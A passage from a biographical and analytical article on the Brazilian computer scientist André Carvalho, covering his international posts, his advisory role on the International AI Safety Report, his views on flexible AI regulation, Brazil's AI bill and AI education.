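Carvalho was most likely elected at the academy's assembly of 29 November 2024, which chose 17 full members, according to PESC, the computing and systems engineering programme at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. His USP profile, as it stood in June 2025, lists terms of office that began in 2024 and many minor memberships, but not the academy. He is unlikely to have left out such a notable honour, so the profile was probably written before he received it. The academy's list of new members for 2025 would show whether he was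 elected at that assembly.

His section within the academy is also unconfirmed, but engineering sciences is the best guess. In the 2026 list, that section includes two researchers in neighbouring fields, Altigran Soares da Silva, who works on databases, data mining and AI, and Marley Vellasco, who works on neural networks and machine learning.

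## International posts, the AI Safety Report and his views on AI

Carvalho's career abroad began with his doctorate at Kent and continued with visiting posts, committee seats and work on the International AI Safety Report. He has made most of his public statements about the risks of AI since 2023, when planning for that report began.

### Posts and committees abroad

Outside Brazil, he has been an associate professor at the University of Guelph in Canada, a visiting professor at Kent, and a visiting researcher at the University of Porto in Portugal and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Entrevista com André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho* (2023), an interview in the *Revista da CGU*, the journal of Brazil's federal comptroller's office, lists all four posts without dates in its closing biography. The Turing Institute opened in 2015,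 so he visited between then and 2023. The Guelph post is harder to date, but he may have held it while on leave from the ICMC, which had employed him since 1994.

His other links with foreign universities are memberships rather than jobs. USP lists him as an associate member of the University of Waikato's AI institute in New Zealand. He also sits on the strategy and partnerships board of a doctoral training centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI at the University of Bath in England.

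From 2013 to 2017 he was on the board of the International Association for Statistical Computing. He leads the working group on machine learning and data mining at the International Federation for Information Processing, an umbrella body for computing societies. He has also served on the Latin American and Caribbean steering committee of INGSA, a network on scientific advice to governments, and on the steering committee of a Canadian-funded project on AI for global health. He has reviewed grant proposals for funders in Canada, Chile, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

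The evidence for these roles again comes mostly from his own CV. His seat on the panel of the International AI Safety Report is better documented, because the British government published the list of members.

### From Bletchley to the first report

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government (2025), the governments present agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. The hosts asked each country to name an expert, and Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation invited Carvalho, Jornal da USP reported.

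The review was originally called the State of the Science Report. The UK government renamed it when it announced the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Carvalho's USP profile still uses the old name and describes the panel as British, although nearly all its members came from other countries and international bodies.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the procedure. Bengio, as Chair, decided the scope with advice from the panel and appointed the writers. The panel had to meet at least twice for each report to comment on drafts. A secretariat collected the comments and coordinated the changes, and the members then received a near-final version. If they could not agree, Bengio decided, and a member who still objected could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

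Carvalho's account in Jornal da USP agrees with most of this. He recalled regular meetings at which each expert had to suggest changes and additions. But he said a committee of editors was in charge of the final wording, whereas under the rules Bengio was. He may have meant that the writers did the editing, which is compatible with the rules as long as Bengio had the last word.

The only other Brazilian involved was Teresa Ludermir, a senior adviser and a professor at UFPE, where Carvalho took his first two degrees. Governments chose the members of the panel, while Bengio chose the senior advisers, whose task was to guide and support the writers. Both Brazilians already appear in these roles in the interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). 75 experts contributed to that report, and 96 contributed to the full report of January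 2025.

Carvalho therefore advised on the report but did not write it, even though dblp counts it among his publications. Both versions also carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Panel members were also tasked with sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Carvalho did this in an interview with the university newspaper five weeks after publication.

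### The risks in the report

The report covers only general-purpose AI. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, sorts the risks into three classes:

| Class | Risks in the January 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers, bias, loss of control |
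| Systemic risks | Job losses, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy, copyright infringement |

The classes differ in how the harm arises. A criminal who clones a voice to commit fraud is using AI maliciously. If a chatbot gives a patient false medical advice, nobody intended the harm, so it counts as a malfunction. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI in a society. For example, if many hospitals and banks depend on the same few models, one fault could disrupt all of them at once.

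The summary in Jornal da USP instead lists three main concerns: more powerful malicious individuals, easier access to chemical and biological weapons, and autonomous weapons. The first two belong to malicious use, but the report has no heading for autonomous weapons. The nearest is loss of control, meaning future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The two risks are distinct, because a weapon that selects its own targets could still be doing what its commander wanted. Bengio described a broad consensus that AI at the time could not cause a loss of control, and wide disagreement about how likely one was within the next several years.

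The newspaper also attributes several proposals to the report, including priority for clean energy and a balanced approach to regulation, but correctly notes in the same article that the report contains no policy recommendations. The call for balance resembles what Carvalho argued in 2023, so it is safer to treat it as his opinion.

### The 2026 edition

Carvalho stayed on for the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February 2026. His name is in its author list, and Ludermir was again a senior adviser. Two shorter updates came out between the editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities in October, and a second update by Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards and risk management in November. Both refer readers to the 2026 panel for the advisers' names. Carvalho was Brazil's nominee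 in the British list of July 2025, so he probably advised on the updates too.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and say that the panel endorses no particular policy. They also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The assessment no longer covers bias, environmental impact, privacy or copyright, as it did in 2025. The change was made partly to complement the work of a new United Nations panel on AI, which covers broader concerns. Ludermir is Brazil's member of that UN panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 2026).

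The change moved the report away from some of the subjects Carvalho has discussed most. In his interviews and articles, he has concentrated on fairness, privacy, energy, education and jobs.

### AI safety as a public health problem

His best-known argument about safety compares AI to a virus. He told Jornal da USP that a virus can spread rapidly around the world if one country fails to take effective preventive measures. Likewise, he argued, there will always be a "weak link in the chain" that undermines everyone's safety without a coordinated global AI policy.

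The comparison works best for models that anyone can download. Bengio notes that once developers release a model's weights, they cannot withdraw every copy. Criminals in any country can then use a model released under another country's lax rules. The comparison works less well for a biased hiring program, which mainly harms people who apply to the companies using it.

Another difference is that a new virus can emerge almost anywhere, while a few Western countries and China do most of the research and development on general-purpose AI. A gap in one of these countries' rules matters far more than a gap elsewhere, at least for the most capable models. Carvalho's argument is therefore a good reason for Brazil to want international rules, but Brazil's own rules can address only part of the danger.

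### Flexible regulation and Brazil's AI bill

Carvalho favours flexible regulation for two reasons. In March 2025, he argued that technology advances so fast that any legislation can soon become obsolete. Two years earlier, in the *Entrevista com André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho*, he had said that regulation should control risks and abuses without harming scientific progress or the new products and services that create well-paid jobs.

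In the same interview, however, he called Brazil's data protection act, which is modelled on the European one, a very good law. He also wanted AI systems to be fair, secure and sustainable, and recommended UNESCO's ethical principles.

Brazilian digital rights campaigners start with the people AI might harm. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of civil society groups, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that regulation is a fundamental safeguard against AI that perpetuates discrimination. In its view, developers need to build in transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards. If a program unfairly refuses someone a loan, that person can rely on a legal duty but gets little help from a guideline the lender may reinterpret. The coalition also denied that regulation must hold back progress, and listed innovation and scientific advances among its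 benefits.

Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, also started from the premise of rapid change but drew the opposite conclusion from Carvalho. When the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets in December 2026, Motta said that a market changing so quickly needs clear rules. His remarks, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, concern competition between platforms, not AI safety.

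Carvalho's objection is strong against rules that name a particular technique or limit computing power, since these can be out of date within a few years. It is much weaker against a ban on discrimination, which prohibits a result whatever technique a company uses. Legislators could put duties of this second kind in the statute and let a regulator revise the technical details. Carvalho did not specify in either interview which duties he would make binding.

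Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, contains rules of both kinds. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. The bill classifies AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different obligations for each level. Vilela, writing in BSB Capital, listed four levels: excessive, high, medium and low. The bill would prohibit systems in the excessive level, including those that predict crimes and those that select and attack targets without human intervention. Autonomous weapons are therefore part of the Brazilian debate, although the university newspaper was wrong to list them among the safety report's main concerns.

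The bill then went to the Chamber, where it has moved slowly. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, called for a "living law" at a conference in Lisbon (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). The phrase suggests an approach similar to Carvalho's. A few days later Motta put off the vote until the Chamber and the Senate agreed (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July Congress had postponed the vote until after that year's elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

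The bill still appears to be waiting for a vote in the Chamber. Grandi (2026) reported in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* that on 2 December 2026 Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, which is due to start on 23 December. The 2027 budget was a main priority. If the AI bill misses this window, it will be left to the deputies who take office in February 2027.

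### Training, jobs and the Brazilian AI plan

Carvalho discusses education more often than any other subject. He wants students in every field to learn about AI, because professionals who understand it can judge where it is useful in their own work. He warned in Jornal da USP that if Brazil does not invest widely in such training, only part of the population will benefit from the opportunities AI creates.

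He argued that companies compete across borders, partly on the productivity of their workers, so a country that does not train its workforce to use AI will lose competitiveness and, with it, jobs. He added that countries with weaker education systems already feel the effects more intensely, but he offered no figures for this. The safety report is more cautious about the overall effect on employment. Bengio writes that many economists expect new jobs and higher demand in other sectors to make up for some or even all of the losses.

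In the 2023 interview, Carvalho said Brazil ranked 12th in the world for scientific articles on AI, just below Canada, and had about ten new undergraduate courses in AI and data science. But he said the country struggled to keep talented people in research because scholarships were small, salaries elsewhere were much higher, and, unlike in several other countries, the years spent on a master's or doctorate did not count as time in employment.

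This concern explains his criticism of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, which the federal government released in 2024. He welcomed the plan as a sign that Brazil did not intend to fall behind, but he thinks it supports infrastructure much more than research and the training of qualified people, which he considers the main sources of progress in AI.

The safety report contains evidence for the opposing view. According to Bengio, the global divide in AI research is due in significant part to unequal access to the very expensive computing power needed to develop general-purpose AI. Most low- and middle-income countries have much less of it than rich ones. Without it, well-trained researchers can study general-purpose models but can't build competitive ones, and many may emigrate to places where they can.

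Carvalho had made a similar point in the *Entrevista com André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho*, where he complained that large AI centres abroad could receive 100 times as much money as Brazilian ones and had far better infrastructure, staff and equipment. He said this left the Brazilian centres barely competitive. The two statements are compatible if he thinks the country needs more of everything and that the plan gets the proportions wrong, though he did not say what the right proportions would be.

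The answer also depends on the kind of AI Brazil wants. Computing power is essential for training a large language model from scratch, but skilled people are probably scarcer than computing power for much of the work Carvalho's group does, such as tuning decision trees or building classifiers for biological sequences. His criticism is more convincing for a country that mainly wants to apply AI than for one that hopes to compete with the leading developers.

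### His latest statement

In January 2026 Carvalho published an article on responsible AI, *Promoção da evolução responsável de inteligência artificial e tecnologias correlatas*, in *Computação Brasil*, the magazine of the Brazilian Computer Society. His co-authors were Claudia Bauzer Medeiros, a specialist in scientific data at the University of Campinas and a former president of the society, and Wagner Meira Jr., a data mining researcher at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. The three object that people now use "AI" as a synonym for large language models, which are only one part of the field. They want Brazil to support research in the other parts too, including the mathematical foundations.

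They call for more control over language models and more predictability, including guarantees that answers are truthful. They also want new processors to balance performance against water use, energy use and carbon emissions.

Most of the argument about ethics concerns how to put principles into practice. Carvalho and colleagues list five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, justice, autonomy and transparency. These are abstract, and their meaning can vary between cultures and legal systems, or even within one institution. The article therefore proposes measurements, acceptable limits, and procedures to verify and accredit systems. For a program that assesses loan applications, this might mean measuring how often it rejects equally creditworthy men and women, setting a maximum difference between the two rates, and having an outside body check the result. This approach is more demanding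 than the flexible model he described in 2025, because meaningful accreditation requires somebody with the power to refuse it.

The article does not discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, although its author note mentions Carvalho's role in the safety report. He does not appear to have published anything else on these extreme risks in 2026. His fullest public comment on international AI safety is still the comparison with viruses, and he has not said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.
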